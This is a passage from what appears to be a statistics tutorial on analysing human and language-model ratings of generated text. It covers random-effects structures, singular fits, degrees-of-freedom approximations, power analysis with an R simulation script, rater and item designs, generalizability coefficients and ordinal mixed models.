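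A language model used as a rater can also be a source of randomness. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four language models score treatment recommendations for 16 synthetic diabetes patients, and repeated every combination of conditions three times. They treated the four raters as fixed effects, which suits a study about those four models, and included random effects for patient, prompt order and run. Recommendations written with reference documents scored 13.6 points higher out of 100 than those written without, with a 95% interval of 13.50 to 13.71. However, their mixed-effects model had only one random-effect component for patients, so it had no random slope to let the benefit of the documents vary between patients. With 580,608 scores, the estimate is very precise for these 16 patients, but the interval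 is probably much too narrow for other patients.

### The dispute over random slopes

Barr and colleagues recommend the *maximal* structure, which includes every slope that the design allows and all correlations among a unit's intercept and slopes. (A correlation might mean that strict raters see larger gaps between systems.) They simulated experiments with 24 people and 12 or 24 items, in which every person and item could respond differently to the two conditions. When the model had only random intercepts, a test at the 5% level gave false positives in 44% of experiments with 12 items and 50% of those with 24. With the maximal model, the false positive rate was about 6%.

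Two groups, which include developers of lme4 and leading users of mixed models, objected to the maximal structure. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argued in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that most experiments have too little data for it. They reanalysed an experiment with 56 people, 32 items and three two-level factors, for which the maximal model had 72 variances and covariances. They removed those that did not significantly improve the fit, which left random intercepts for people and items and one random slope for items. The conclusions about the three factors stayed the same.

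Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, measured how much the extra terms reduce power. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions. When the conditions affected everyone equally, the maximal model detected the true effect in 36% of experiments, compared with 46% for a model with only random intercepts. Because a variance can't be negative, chance variation makes the estimated slope variances too large on average, which makes the test too cautious.

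| Simulation | Random effects in the model | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr and colleagues: slopes vary, 24 people, 24 items | Intercepts only | 49.8% | 53% |
| Barr and colleagues: slopes vary, 24 people, 24 items | Maximal | 5.6% | 59% |
| Matuschek and colleagues: no variation in slopes, 50 people, 20 items | Intercepts only | 5.1% | 46% |
| Matuschek and colleagues: no variation in slopes, 50 people, 20 items | Maximal | 3.0% | 36% |

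The power figures for Barr and colleagues are corrected for excess false positives. Without that correction, the intercepts-only model would appear to have 94% power. The two simulations used different effects, so power is comparable only within each pair of rows.

Matuschek and colleagues propose starting with the maximal model and removing terms one at a time until a removal makes the fit significantly worse. They check this with a *likelihood-ratio test*, which compares how probable the data are under the models with and without the term. They set the significance threshold at 0.2 because the usual 0.05 would discard too many slopes. This method had more power than the maximal model when slopes varied only a little. Its false-positive rate never rose much above the maximal model's highest rate.

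Barr and colleagues had also tested such methods and found little gain in power. They objected that in a small study these methods will often drop a slope that really exists because the data provide too little evidence for it. The many possible thresholds and orders of removal also let researchers choose the version that suits them. In reply, Matuschek and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants more protection against false positives can lower the significance level, which has a known effect, instead of relying on a model that is too conservative by an unknown amount.

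Much of this disagreement comes from differences in their simulations. Barr and colleagues drew the variances of slopes and noise from the same range, so the effect often varied between people by as much as the noise. Matuschek and colleagues capped the standard deviation of the slopes at 0.4 times that of the noise, and near that limit their procedure almost always kept the maximal model.

The Bangla raters fall just beyond that limit. The gap between any two systems varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of about 0.37 points, which is 0.46 times the noise standard deviation of 0.8. The mean square for this variation was 32 times the residual mean square, so any sensible selection procedure would have kept the rater slopes. The variation may be smaller in other tasks that rate generated text, but dropping the slopes is justified only if they are negligible, which a panel of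 three or four people can seldom show. An analyst who wants to generalize to other raters and items should keep the slopes for system and simplify the rest.

### Two parameters instead of 36

The number of parameters in the maximal structure grows quickly with the number of systems. With *k* systems, each rater or item has an intercept and *k* − 1 slopes, which require *k*(*k* + 1)/2 variances and covariances. Two systems require three of these parameters for raters and three for items, while eight systems require 36 for each. If the raters also have slopes for two datasets and the interaction, the rater parameters increase to 136. The three Bangla raters provide only 24 averages, one for each rater and system, which are too few to estimate 36 parameters. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) reports that maximal models often fail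 to converge even in small designs, and notes that Barr and colleagues did not explain how to treat factors with more than two levels.

A more compact structure replaces the slopes with a second intercept:

`rating ~ system * dataset + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:system) + (1 | item) + (1 | item:system)`

The term `(1 | rater:system)` gives each combination of rater and system its own random departure, b(r, s) in the equation above. The model now has two variances for raters, one for strictness and one for taste, however many systems there are. The same is true for items.

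Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive food and other products, often use this structure. *lmerTest Package* (Kuznetsova, Brockhoff and Christensen, 2017) applies it to a study in which eight trained assessors rated the sharpness of movement on three television sets, each with four picture settings. The software's manual, *Tests in Linear Mixed Effects Models*, uses it for consumers' ratings of ham.

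The saving depends on assuming that raters vary equally in their scores for every system and that their scores for every pair of systems have the same correlation. With the Bangla variances of 0.57 for strictness and 0.07 for taste, that correlation is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.07), or about 0.89.

The assumptions are doubtful when some systems are much more alike than others. Suppose a study compares two prompts for the same language model with a human writer. A rater who likes the model's style will probably like it under both prompts, so raters will vary little in how they compare the prompts and a lot in how they compare the model with the human. The compact model uses an average of these two amounts of variation, so its standard errors will be too large for the difference between the prompts and too small for the differences between the model and the human. Fitting a separate mixed-effects model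 to just the two systems being compared avoids the problem, since two systems need only three parameters per grouping factor, but it leaves less data for estimating each variance.

Simulations of medical trials in which a few hospitals alternate between treatments give some support for keeping the combined term. In *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods* (2026), the models that generally protected best against false positives had a random effect for each combination of hospital and period, which plays much the same role as `rater:system`. Whether the hospitals themselves had fixed or random intercepts mattered less.

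### Singular fits and convergence warnings

When a model has too many random effects for the data, lme4 will often print the message "boundary (singular) fit". According to lme4's help page *Test Fitted Model for (Near) Singularity*, this means that some variance, or some combination of variances, is estimated as zero or nearly zero. In a model with slopes, the sign may be a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Larger models can be singular without any such sign. Bates and colleagues reanalysed a maximal model with plausible-looking estimates. A principal components analysis, which counts the independent directions in which the people or items vary, found only four for people and five for items, although the model assumed eight for each.

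The estimated variance of raters' taste can be zero by chance even when their tastes differ. If three raters score two systems on 30 items, and tastes and noise vary as much as in the Bangla study, this happens in about one study in five. The test then uses the residual as its error term, as if the analyst had left out the rater slopes, and the p-value can be far too small. The lme4 manual, as quoted in Quantargo's *check singularity*, also warns that singular models may have low power and that standard tests may be inappropriate for them.

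A variance estimate of zero is sometimes wrong, because the software searches for the best values step by step and can get stuck. Another lme4 test log on win-builder includes two datasets for which one search method with one particular setting incorrectly gives a variance of zero. Changing either the method or the setting fixes the error. It is therefore worth refitting a singular model with another optimizer before simplifying it.

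A *convergence warning*, by contrast, means that the search may not have found the best values. The cause can be an error in the data. lme4's *Troubleshooting* page mentions variables of the wrong type, such as a number that R has read as a category. The opposite mistake, reading a category as a number, is easy to make with systems. If a table codes eight systems as 1 to 8, R will fit one straight line through the codes, as though system 8 were seven steps away from system 1. Barr and colleagues suggest first checking for mistakes in the data or the model and allowing the search more steps. The analyst should also look for raters with very few ratings in some conditions before simplifying the random effects.

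If the problem remains, the analyst should remove the correlations before the slopes. In Barr and colleagues' simulations, models without correlations performed almost as well as maximal ones. For more than two systems, the compact structure is usually the easiest way to simplify. Bates and colleagues caution that the double bar in lme4, as in `(1 + system || rater)`, removes correlations as expected only after the analyst has converted the categories into numerical variables.

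If the estimated taste variance is still zero, the analyst can average each rater's scores for each system and run a paired t-test on the raters' differences. This test doesn't set the variance to zero, but its result generalizes only to new raters of the same items. The analyst can also fit a Bayesian model with an informative prior for the variance, though with three raters the result will depend heavily on the prior.

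A paper should describe its final random-effects structure in full. Barr and colleagues found that six of the 20 articles using mixed models in one psycholinguistics journal gave no information about the random effects. They suggest that researchers who drop a random slope should state the assumption in ordinary words, for example that all raters see the same difference between the systems. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) also asks for the number of clusters, such as raters, and the *intraclass correlation*, the similarity of ratings within a cluster.

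### Checking the residuals

A *residual* is the difference between a rating and the model's prediction for it. The linear mixed model assumes that the residuals, not the ratings themselves, are roughly normal and equally spread. The usual check is to plot residuals against predictions. Ratings on a 1-to-5 scale always produce diagonal stripes in this plot, which are harmless by themselves. They appear because a prediction of 4.2, for example, can only leave residuals of −3.2, −2.2, −1.2, −0.2 or 0.8.

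Residuals that spread less near the top or bottom of the scale suggest a more serious problem. If most outputs from the best systems score 5, raters can't show which system is better, and an ordinal model may suit the data more. Plotting the residuals separately for each rater shows whether some raters' scores vary more than others'. If one person uses only 3 and 4 and another uses the whole scale, the model's single noise variance is too large for the first and too small for the second. Checking the estimated random effects is also useful, since one rater with an extreme preference can account for most of the estimated variance in taste in a small panel. Refitting the model without that rater shows how much the conclusion depends on them.

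### Degrees of freedom

To test a difference between systems, the software divides the estimated difference by its standard error, which gives the *t-value*. The cut-off for significance at the 5% level depends on the degrees of freedom. It is 1.96 with unlimited degrees of freedom, 2.14 with 14 and 4.30 with two.

In a mixed model, the degrees of freedom for a test can be far smaller than the number of ratings. The 180 reaction times in the first win-builder log came from 18 people, and the test of how those times changed from day to day had 17 degrees of freedom, one less than the number of people. In the television study, eight assessors gave 192 ratings, and the comparison of the three sets had (3 − 1) × (8 − 1) = 14 degrees of freedom.

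For unbalanced or crossed data, there is generally no exact way to calculate a p-value from a t-value, which is why lme4 prints t-values without p-values. Many researchers have used 1.96 as the cut-off for t anyway, and Howcroft and Rieser criticize an earlier power analysis by Card and colleagues for doing so. In Barr and colleagues' simulations with 12 items, the maximal model had a false-positive rate of 7.2% with this cut-off, compared with 5.9% with the likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood-ratio test can also produce p-values that are too small, as it did in Kuznetsova and colleagues' simulations with 15 treatments and only 60 observations. In those simulations, two approximations to the degrees of freedom gave nearly correct p-values.

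The *Satterthwaite* approximation asks how uncertain the estimated standard error is, and finds the t-distribution that best matches that uncertainty. In outline, if the squared standard error is the sum of a part V₁ from raters and a part V₂ from items, then for *R* raters and *N* items:

degrees of freedom ≈ (V₁ + V₂)² / [ V₁² / (*R* − 1) + V₂² / (*N* − 1) ]

Suppose three raters judge 290 items, and the raters' contribution, V₁, makes up 90% of the variance of the estimate. The formula then gives about 2.5 degrees of freedom, so having 290 items hardly helps. With 30 raters, V₁ would be a tenth as large, and the degrees of freedom would rise to about 115.

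The *Kenward-Roger* approximation also starts from the uncertainty in the variances, but first adjusts the standard errors for small samples. Both methods work best with models fitted by REML, and they usually give similar p-values. Kenward-Roger tends to be more reliable for small or unbalanced data, but it is slow. On a dataset of about 5,000 rows, Kuznetsova and colleagues found that Kenward-Roger took more than 300 seconds and Satterthwaite took about one second. Their package, lmerTest, adds either method to lme4's output.

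Neither method can make up for a small panel. Three raters give three estimates of the gap between two systems, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating how the raters' tastes vary. The compact model has 14 degrees of freedom in the Bangla study because it pools this variation across all eight systems. The interval given earlier, 0.46 points on either side of each difference, therefore relies on the assumption that tastes vary equally for every system. If a single pair of systems had the same standard error of 0.22 but only its own two degrees of freedom, the interval would be 0.93 points on either side.

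Both approximations also become unreliable when a variance estimate is at or near zero. The crossover simulations omitted them for this reason and because they took so long to compute. If the model estimates the variance of taste as zero, the reported degrees of freedom can jump from two to hundreds or thousands, even though the raters have supplied no new information. The small p-value that often follows applies only to the people who took part.

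## How many raters and items a comparison needs

Researchers can use the variances in a mixed-effects model to plan a study as well as to analyse one. These variances determine how precisely a given panel can measure the difference between two systems, and therefore the study's power, which is the probability of detecting a true difference.

### The variance of a difference between two systems

Suppose each of *R* raters scores both systems' outputs for each of *I* items. For one rater and one item, A's score minus B's contains the true difference between the systems, the rater's and the item's departures from that difference (their random slopes) and the noise in two ratings. Strictness and item difficulty cancel out. Averaging over the whole table averages *R* rater slopes, *I* item slopes and *R* × *I* pairs of noise terms, so:

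variance of (A − B) = σ²(rater slope) / *R* + σ²(item slope) / *I* + 2 × σ²(noise) / (*R* × *I*)

The earlier version of this formula omitted item slopes and used the variance of raters' taste for a single system. A rater's slope is the difference between their tastes for two systems, so its variance is twice as large.

The formula applies when the analyst codes the systems one unit apart, for example as −0.5 and 0.5, so that a slope is the whole difference between them. Judd and colleagues use −1 and 1 in their review, so their slopes are half the difference and their slope variances are a quarter as large. An analyst who uses those variances in the formula will greatly overestimate a study's power.

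Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the variances from six sets of ratings, with between 15 and 176 raters each. They rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1, so one point on a 1-to-5 scale becomes 0.25. To represent a high-variance study, which they considered typical of most of the six datasets, they chose standard deviations of 0.11 for rater slopes, 0.14 for item slopes and 0.26 for noise. For three raters and 100 items, the formula gives:

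0.0121/3 + 0.0196/100 + 2 × 0.0676/300 = 0.00403 + 0.00020 + 0.00045 = 0.00468

The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.068. The three raters' tastes account for 86% of the variance. An estimated difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In 80% of studies, the estimate will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. A study therefore has 80% power, the usual target, when the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.19 here.

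| Raters | Items | Ratings for two systems | Standard error | Detectable difference, normal approximation | Detectable difference, *t* with *R* − 1 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 0.068 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 500 | 3,000 | 0.065 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.039 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.025 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 200 | 24,000 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

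With three raters, increasing the number of items fivefold lowers the detectable difference only from 0.19 to 0.18. Using ten raters and 100 items lowers it to 0.11, with a third fewer ratings than the larger three-rater design. Detecting a difference of 0.05, or a fifth of a point on a 1-to-5 scale, takes 24,000 ratings. These figures may be too low, because Card and colleagues seem to have measured slopes from the average of the systems, and the gap between two systems can vary more than one system's distance from that average.

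The normal approximation is misleading for the three-rater designs. It treats the standard error as known, but three people provide only about two degrees of freedom for estimating it, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 4.30. For 80% power, the true difference would then have to be 5.7 standard errors, or 0.39, which is more than a point and a half on a 1-to-5 scale. If the true difference were 0.19, the study would detect it only about 35% of the time. (The last column is slightly pessimistic, since the Satterthwaite approximation gives 2.2 degrees of freedom for three raters and 100 items.)

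Judd and colleagues point out that when one sample is fixed, enlarging the other usually raises power only up to a limit below 100%. With three raters and unlimited items, the power to detect a true difference of 0.1 would be 35% by the normal approximation and about 16% with two degrees of freedom. Judd and colleagues wrote for psychologists, who tend to have many participants and few stimuli, whereas studies of generated text usually have few raters and many items. The same rule of thumb applies in both cases if raters and items vary about equally, which is that ten more raters or items usually help more in a sample of ten than in a sample of 300.

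### How large the studies have been

Card and colleagues also surveyed papers from EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing. They found 97 experiments in which people compared models, and 51 of these used ratings. Only 24% of the 97 reported any significance test, while 63% marked the best result in a table with bold type or a star. Among the experiments with ratings, 69% used 100 items or fewer and 57% collected three ratings per item. The papers omitted the number of raters for 28%.

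Card and colleagues simulated ratings with the variances above and fitted a mixed-effects model to each simulated study to find out what differences such studies could detect. The most common design, three raters and 100 items, had less than 80% power unless the true difference was about 0.2 or more, which matches the formula. They also simulated a low-variance study, with standard deviations of 0.04 for rater slopes, 0.13 for item slopes and 0.16 for noise. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items still required ten or more ratings per item.

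The simulation assumed that every rater judged every item, that ratings followed a normal distribution and that strict raters were no more likely than others to favour a particular system. A result counted as a detection when *t* exceeded 1.96 in the right direction. The three-rater designs have about two degrees of freedom, so this cut-off produces a false positive in about 19% of comparisons between equal systems and overstates the power of those designs. Each estimate came from only 200 simulated experiments, so an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

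Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose the true difference is 0.05 and the study has three raters and 100 items. Even with the lenient cut-off of 1.96, an observed difference has to reach 0.13 to be significant. About 11% of such studies would find a significant advantage for the better system, and their estimates would average 0.17, more than three times the true difference. Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. About 3% of the significant results would favour the wrong system, which is called a Type S (sign) error.

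Researchers still rarely plan for the comparison they want to make. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) includes a power analysis showing that 200 dialogues with five raters each were enough to detect even very slight agreement between raters. But two systems can be impossible to tell apart even when raters agree more than chance would predict. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) reports about 45% power to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations in its mixed-model comparison of ratings across 12 teaching competencies, and advises caution. The study would miss a difference of that size more often than not, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that no such difference exists.

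*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, found that rankings of five to seven systems became stable with about 100 to 200 raters. A ranking counted as stable if its rank correlation with the ranking from the full evaluation was at least 0.95. The listeners chose between pairs of recordings, so these numbers don't carry over directly to 1-to-5 ratings.

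### Simulating a study from pilot data

The formula covers two systems in a complete table. For an unbalanced design or a more complicated model, a researcher can simulate the study instead. The teaching notes *power analyses* describe the steps for the language R: create the design, simulate data, fit the planned model, and repeat many times to see how often the effect is significant. The notes mention the packages designr, simr and faux, but a short script is enough for two systems:

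```r
library(lmerTest)

one_study <- function(R, I, gap, sd_rater, sd_item, sd_noise) {
  d <- expand.grid(rater = 1:R, item = 1:I, system = c(-0.5, 0.5))
  slope <- gap + rnorm(R, 0, sd_rater)[d$rater] +
                 rnorm(I, 0, sd_item)[d$item]
  d$rating <- slope * d$system + rnorm(nrow(d), 0, sd_noise)
  m <- lmer(rating ~ system + (0 + system | rater) +
                     (0 + system | item), data = d)
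  b <- summary(m)$coefficients["system", ]
  b["Pr(>|t|)"] < 0.05 && b["Estimate"] > 0
}

mean(replicate(1000, one_study(10, 100, 0.11, 0.11, 0.14, 0.26)))
```

The function builds a table with one row per rating, draws a slope for each rater and each item, adds noise and fits the model. It then tests whether the better system scored significantly higher, using Satterthwaite degrees of freedom. The last line repeats this a thousand times for ten raters, 100 items and a true difference of 0.11. The estimated power should be a little above 0.7, lower than the 0.8 given by the normal approximation. The script omits rater strictness and item difficulty because they cancel out when the table is complete. An unbalanced design needs them in both the simulated ratings and the model.

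Researchers can estimate the three standard deviations by fitting a mixed-effects model to a pilot study with the same instructions and the same kind of raters. If the pilot model used the compact term `(1 | rater:system)`, they have to double that term's variance to get the variance of the slopes, and do the same for items.

A pilot with few raters gives a poor estimate of how much raters' tastes vary. With three raters, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the slopes runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate with ten raters. Sadab and Sakhawat recommend a small fully crossed pilot for deciding the size of the panel, but a pilot as small as their own three-person panel could easily lead to choosing too few raters. It is therefore sensible to run the simulation with several values of the standard deviation,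 including some from larger published datasets.

The difference between systems assumed in the power calculation should be the smallest one that would matter to the people who will use the systems, because the pilot's estimate is too imprecise to use. Card and colleagues also advise against calculating power after the study from the observed difference. By the normal approximation, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, so the calculation adds no information beyond the p-value.

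### The same items or different ones

Most studies have several people rate each output. Steen and Markert found that, when the aim is to compare systems, giving each rater different documents produced more statistical power than having several raters judge the same ones, for the same total number of ratings.

The variance formula explains why. If *R* raters each judge the same *M* items, the item term is σ²(item slope) / *M*. If each rater has *M* items of their own, the study covers *R* × *M* items, and the term shrinks to σ²(item slope) / (*R* × *M*). The other two terms stay the same. How much this helps depends on how large the item term was to begin with. The table shows four ways to spend 300 ratings per system, with detectable differences from the normal approximation:

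| Design | Different items | Detectable difference, high variance | Detectable difference, low variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters judge the same 100 items | 100 | 0.192 | 0.083 |
| 3 raters judge 100 items each, none shared | 300 | 0.189 | 0.077 |
| 60 raters in 20 groups of three, five items per group | 100 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 60 raters judge five items each, none shared | 300 | 0.075 | 0.045 |

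Moving from three raters to 60 makes far more difference to power than giving each rater separate items. The third row is the design of Steen and Markert's own study. In their simulations, power fell sharply with only a few raters. They based the simulated differences on those observed in their study. They acknowledge that this probably overstates power, but the designs can still be compared.

Judd and colleagues show that when each rater gives the same number of responses, a nested design, where every rater gets different items, is always at least as powerful as a crossed design, where all raters get the same items. But nesting can require an impractical number of items. If 30 raters give 15 responses each, a crossed design needs 15 items and a nested one needs 450. A compromise is to divide the raters into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45.

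In all these designs, each rater judges every system on the same item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested the value of this arrangement in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using machine translations that professional translators had scored by marking errors. They drew many smaller studies from nearly 140,000 ratings and checked how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in another. For English to German, this happened roughly twice as often when the same rater judged all translations of a document as when translations were assigned freely. Rating each translation once also gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

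The simulated studies all drew on the same six or seven translators for each language pair, so they can't show how stable the rankings would be with new translators. Riley and colleagues also caution that their advice may not suit untrained raters or other tasks.

An uneven workload reduces the effective number of raters. If rater *r* supplies a share *p*(*r*) of the ratings for each system, the rater term in a simple average becomes σ²(rater slope) multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. If one crowdworker does 55% of the work and nine others do 5% each, the squared shares add up to 0.325, so these ten people provide about as much information about raters' tastes as three people with equal workloads. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, although very unequal shares worked better in their English-to-Chinese data. They attribute that result to raters who agreed about the systems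 overall but disagreed about individual documents.

In a fully nested design, where no two people judge the same output, researchers can't measure agreement between raters or use it to spot someone who misunderstood the task. Each output's score also depends on one person's opinion, which is too little for choosing the best summary of an article or for checking whether an automatic metric scores individual texts correctly. Researchers can keep some of this information by having all raters judge a small shared set of items in addition to their own.

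A comparison of systems can be reliable even when raters agree little on single outputs. Steen and Markert found agreement of only 0.22 on the coherence of individual summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. But when they repeatedly split the ratings into halves that shared no raters or documents, the systems' averages in the two halves had a mean correlation of 0.96. Those averages ranged widely, from 3.52 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and the correlation would have been lower for systems of similar quality.

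When human ratings serve as a standard for judging models, collecting more ratings per item can be better than collecting more items. For example, a researcher may want to know how closely a model's scores match the spread of human opinion on each item, and a single rating can't show that spread. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that extra ratings per item were the better use of a budget when the metric was the average error in predicting human responses, while extra items were better when the metric counted how often one model came closer than the other. Pandita and colleagues compared designs with 1,000 labels in total. For an average-error metric, they obtained their lowest p-value with 100 raters for each of ten conversations when their bootstrap kept raters' identities across conversations, and with 40 labels for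 each of 25 conversations when it did not.

### The generalizability coefficient

Power is calculated for a difference of a chosen size. Researchers who rank many systems sometimes calculate a *generalizability coefficient* instead, the share of the variance in the systems' averages that reflects real differences between them. A conventional target is 0.8. In generalizability theory, a *G-study* first estimates how much variance comes from each *facet*, or source of measurement error, such as raters and items. A *decision study*, or D-study, then uses those estimates to predict the coefficient for other numbers of raters and items.

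Sadab and Sakhawat carried out both for their Bangla emoji ratings. With *R* raters and *I* items, the coefficient is:

G = σ²(system) / [ σ²(system) + σ²(system × rater) / *R* + σ²(system × item) / *I* + σ²(noise) / (*R* × *I*) ]

They report G = 0.336 for their three raters and 290 sentences. According to their decision study, reaching 0.8 with the same sentences would take 27 raters, and reaching 0.9 would take 70. Three raters could not reach 0.8 with any number of sentences, because adding sentences does not reduce the system-by-rater term.

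Even 27 raters is too optimistic. The published mean square for systems (11.85) is smaller than that for the system-by-rater interaction (20.25), so the unbiased estimate of σ²(system) is negative, and allowing for variation among sentences would not make it positive. Ignoring the sentences, the unbiased estimates give G = 1 − 1/F, which is −0.71 for an F of 0.59. Analysts usually replace a negative variance estimate with zero, in which case no number of raters would be enough.

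A value of 0.336 requires σ²(system) to be about 0.012, which is close to the variance of the eight averages (0.014) before any correction for taste. Three raters are too few to rule out a true value that large. But if the true standard deviation between systems were half as large, a G of 0.8 would require more than 100 raters.

A study with a G of 0.8 may also be unable to separate some pairs of systems. With 27 raters, the smallest difference the Bangla study could detect with 80% power would be about 0.2 points, and the observed scores of its best and worst systems were only 0.34 apart. Adding one very bad system would raise G without making the other eight any easier to tell apart. The standard error of the difference between two systems is more useful for choosing between them.

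### Raters as a fixed facet

The coefficient depends on which facets the analyst treats as random. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated scores for 120 emails from language learners, rated by three language models under four wordings of the instructions. The coefficient here measures how reliably the scores distinguish the emails. If the three models stand for any capable model, it is 0.93 for one run of every combination. If the conclusion is only about these three models, their disagreements about particular emails count as part of what the study measures, and the coefficient rises to 0.98.

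The same choice greatly changes the Bangla result. If the three raters and 290 sentences are the only ones of interest, the relevant F is 18.62, and the coefficient is 1 − 1/18.62, or about 0.95. The ranking then describes these three people's average preferences very reliably.

A few raters can show little about raters in general. Kishore estimates the variance in strictness among the three models used as raters at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore suggests reporting such intervals, fitting a Bayesian model, or treating the three raters as fixed effects and limiting the claim to them.

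A high coefficient can also come from a shared bias. Kishore built a preference for longer emails into the simulated models' scores, and the reliability analysis counted it as real variation between emails. The bias showed up only when the scores were compared with human ratings and the length of each email. Length may have had a similar influence on the Bangla ratings. The systems' average number of emojis per sentence ranged from 2.6 to 5 and accounted for 79% of the variance in their average ratings. One rater strongly favoured longer answers, and another showed no clear preference. A larger panel could show how common that preference is among Bangla speakers, but separating the effect of length from how well the emojis fit the sentence requires comparing answers of equal length.

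## When to treat ratings as ordered categories instead of numbers

The models so far treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the labels on a rating scale guarantee only their order. A rater may give 4s freely and save 5s for exceptional texts, so a text must improve much more to move from 4 to 5 than from 3 to 4. Data are *ordinal* if only their order is known and *interval*, or metric, if equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in quality. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether they may analyse ordinal ratings as if they were interval data.

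### A hidden score cut by thresholds

The *cumulative link mixed model* (CLMM) does not assume equal steps between adjacent ratings. In this model, a rater forms a continuous impression of each text, the *latent score*, and gives the rating whose range contains that score. Four thresholds, τ(1) to τ(4), separate the five categories of a 1-to-5 scale. The latent score is the sum of the same effects and noise as a rating in the linear mixed model, but without the overall mean, because the thresholds already determine whether ratings tend to be high or low.

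Nobody observes the latent score, so its unit is arbitrary. A model with a *probit* link gives the noise a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A *logit* link uses the similar logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.8, so its coefficients are larger. The two links usually lead to the same conclusions.

If η stands for everything in the sum except the noise, the probit model gives the probability of a rating of *k* or lower as:

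P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τ(k) − η)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The probability of a 4 is the probability of a 4 or lower minus the probability of a 3 or lower. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) shows how the thresholds follow from the ratings. If 10% of the ratings are 1s, the first threshold is −1.28, because 10% of the distribution lies below that value. If another 15% are 2s, the second threshold is −0.67, because 25% lies below it. Software estimates the thresholds together with the differences between systems.

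In R, the function `clmm` from the package *ordinal* takes nearly the same formula as lme4:

`clmm(rating ~ system * dataset + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:system) + (1 | item) + (1 | item:system), link = "probit")`

The ratings must be stored as an ordered factor. The reasoning for choosing random effects is the same as in a linear model, because one person's ratings are still not independent when treated as ordered categories.

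### How a ceiling creates an interaction

Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and system A is half a latent unit better than system B on both meeting transcripts and news articles. News is easier to summarize, so both systems score 1.5 units higher there. The model then predicts these ratings:

| Dataset | System | Latent mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
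| Meetings | B | 0.0 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 3.00 |
| Meetings | A | 0.5 | 2% | 14% | 34% | 34% | 16% | 3.48 |
| News | B | 1.5 | under 1% | 2% | 14% | 34% | 50% | 4.32 |
| News | A | 2.0 | under 1% | 1% | 6% | 24% | 69% | 4.62 |

A's latent advantage over B is the same on both datasets, but A leads by 0.48 points on meetings and only 0.30 on news. The gap is smaller on news because of a *ceiling effect*: half of B's news summaries get a 5, so a rater who likes A's version even better can't give it a higher rating. With about 760 independent ratings of each system on each dataset, fitting a linear model would give a significant system-by-dataset interaction in 80% of studies.

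The average ratings do show an interaction, but it would be a mistake to conclude that A improves news summaries less than meeting summaries. If A led on meetings but trailed on news, the ceiling could not explain the reversal, because a higher latent mean always gives a higher average rating if the thresholds and the spread of latent scores stay the same.

An ordinal model can't make up for missing information when nearly all ratings are at the top of the scale. If 95% of one system's ratings are 5s, a system half a unit better on the model's latent scale would get about 98% 5s. With 300 ratings per system, the comparison would rest on roughly 20 ratings below 5. Using harder items or a scale with more room at the top would help more than changing the model.

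### False positives, misses and reversed means

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that treating ordinal data as numbers can produce false positives, hide true differences and reverse the order of two means. They found the same errors in tests of interactions. Averaging several ordinal items, as in a Likert scale, did not prevent these errors.

Unequal spread is enough to cause all three errors. Take the same thresholds and compare a steady system, whose latent scores have a standard deviation of 1, with erratic systems whose scores have a standard deviation of 2:

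| System | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Average rating | Error in comparison with the steady system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.5 | 1 | 4.32 | n/a |
| Erratic, equal mean | 1.5 | 2 | 3.97 | False positive |
| Erratic, much higher mean | 2.2 | 2 | 4.32 | Miss |
| Erratic, slightly higher mean | 1.7 | 2 | 4.08 | Reversed means |

The scale caps the erratic systems' best scores at 5 but still allows low scores for their failures. A CLMM with the usual assumption of equal spread would also rank the steady system above the one in the last row. To avoid the reversal, the model must estimate a separate standard deviation for each system.

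The reversal is also probably not always an error. The system in the last row gets a slightly larger share of 5s than the steady system, but it also gets a 1 or 2 for 14% of its outputs, compared with 2% for the steady system. Its higher latent mean depends on how far its best outputs lie above the top threshold, which the model estimates from the shape of the normal curve. Someone choosing a summarizer for medical records might reasonably prefer the steady system, which has the higher average rating.

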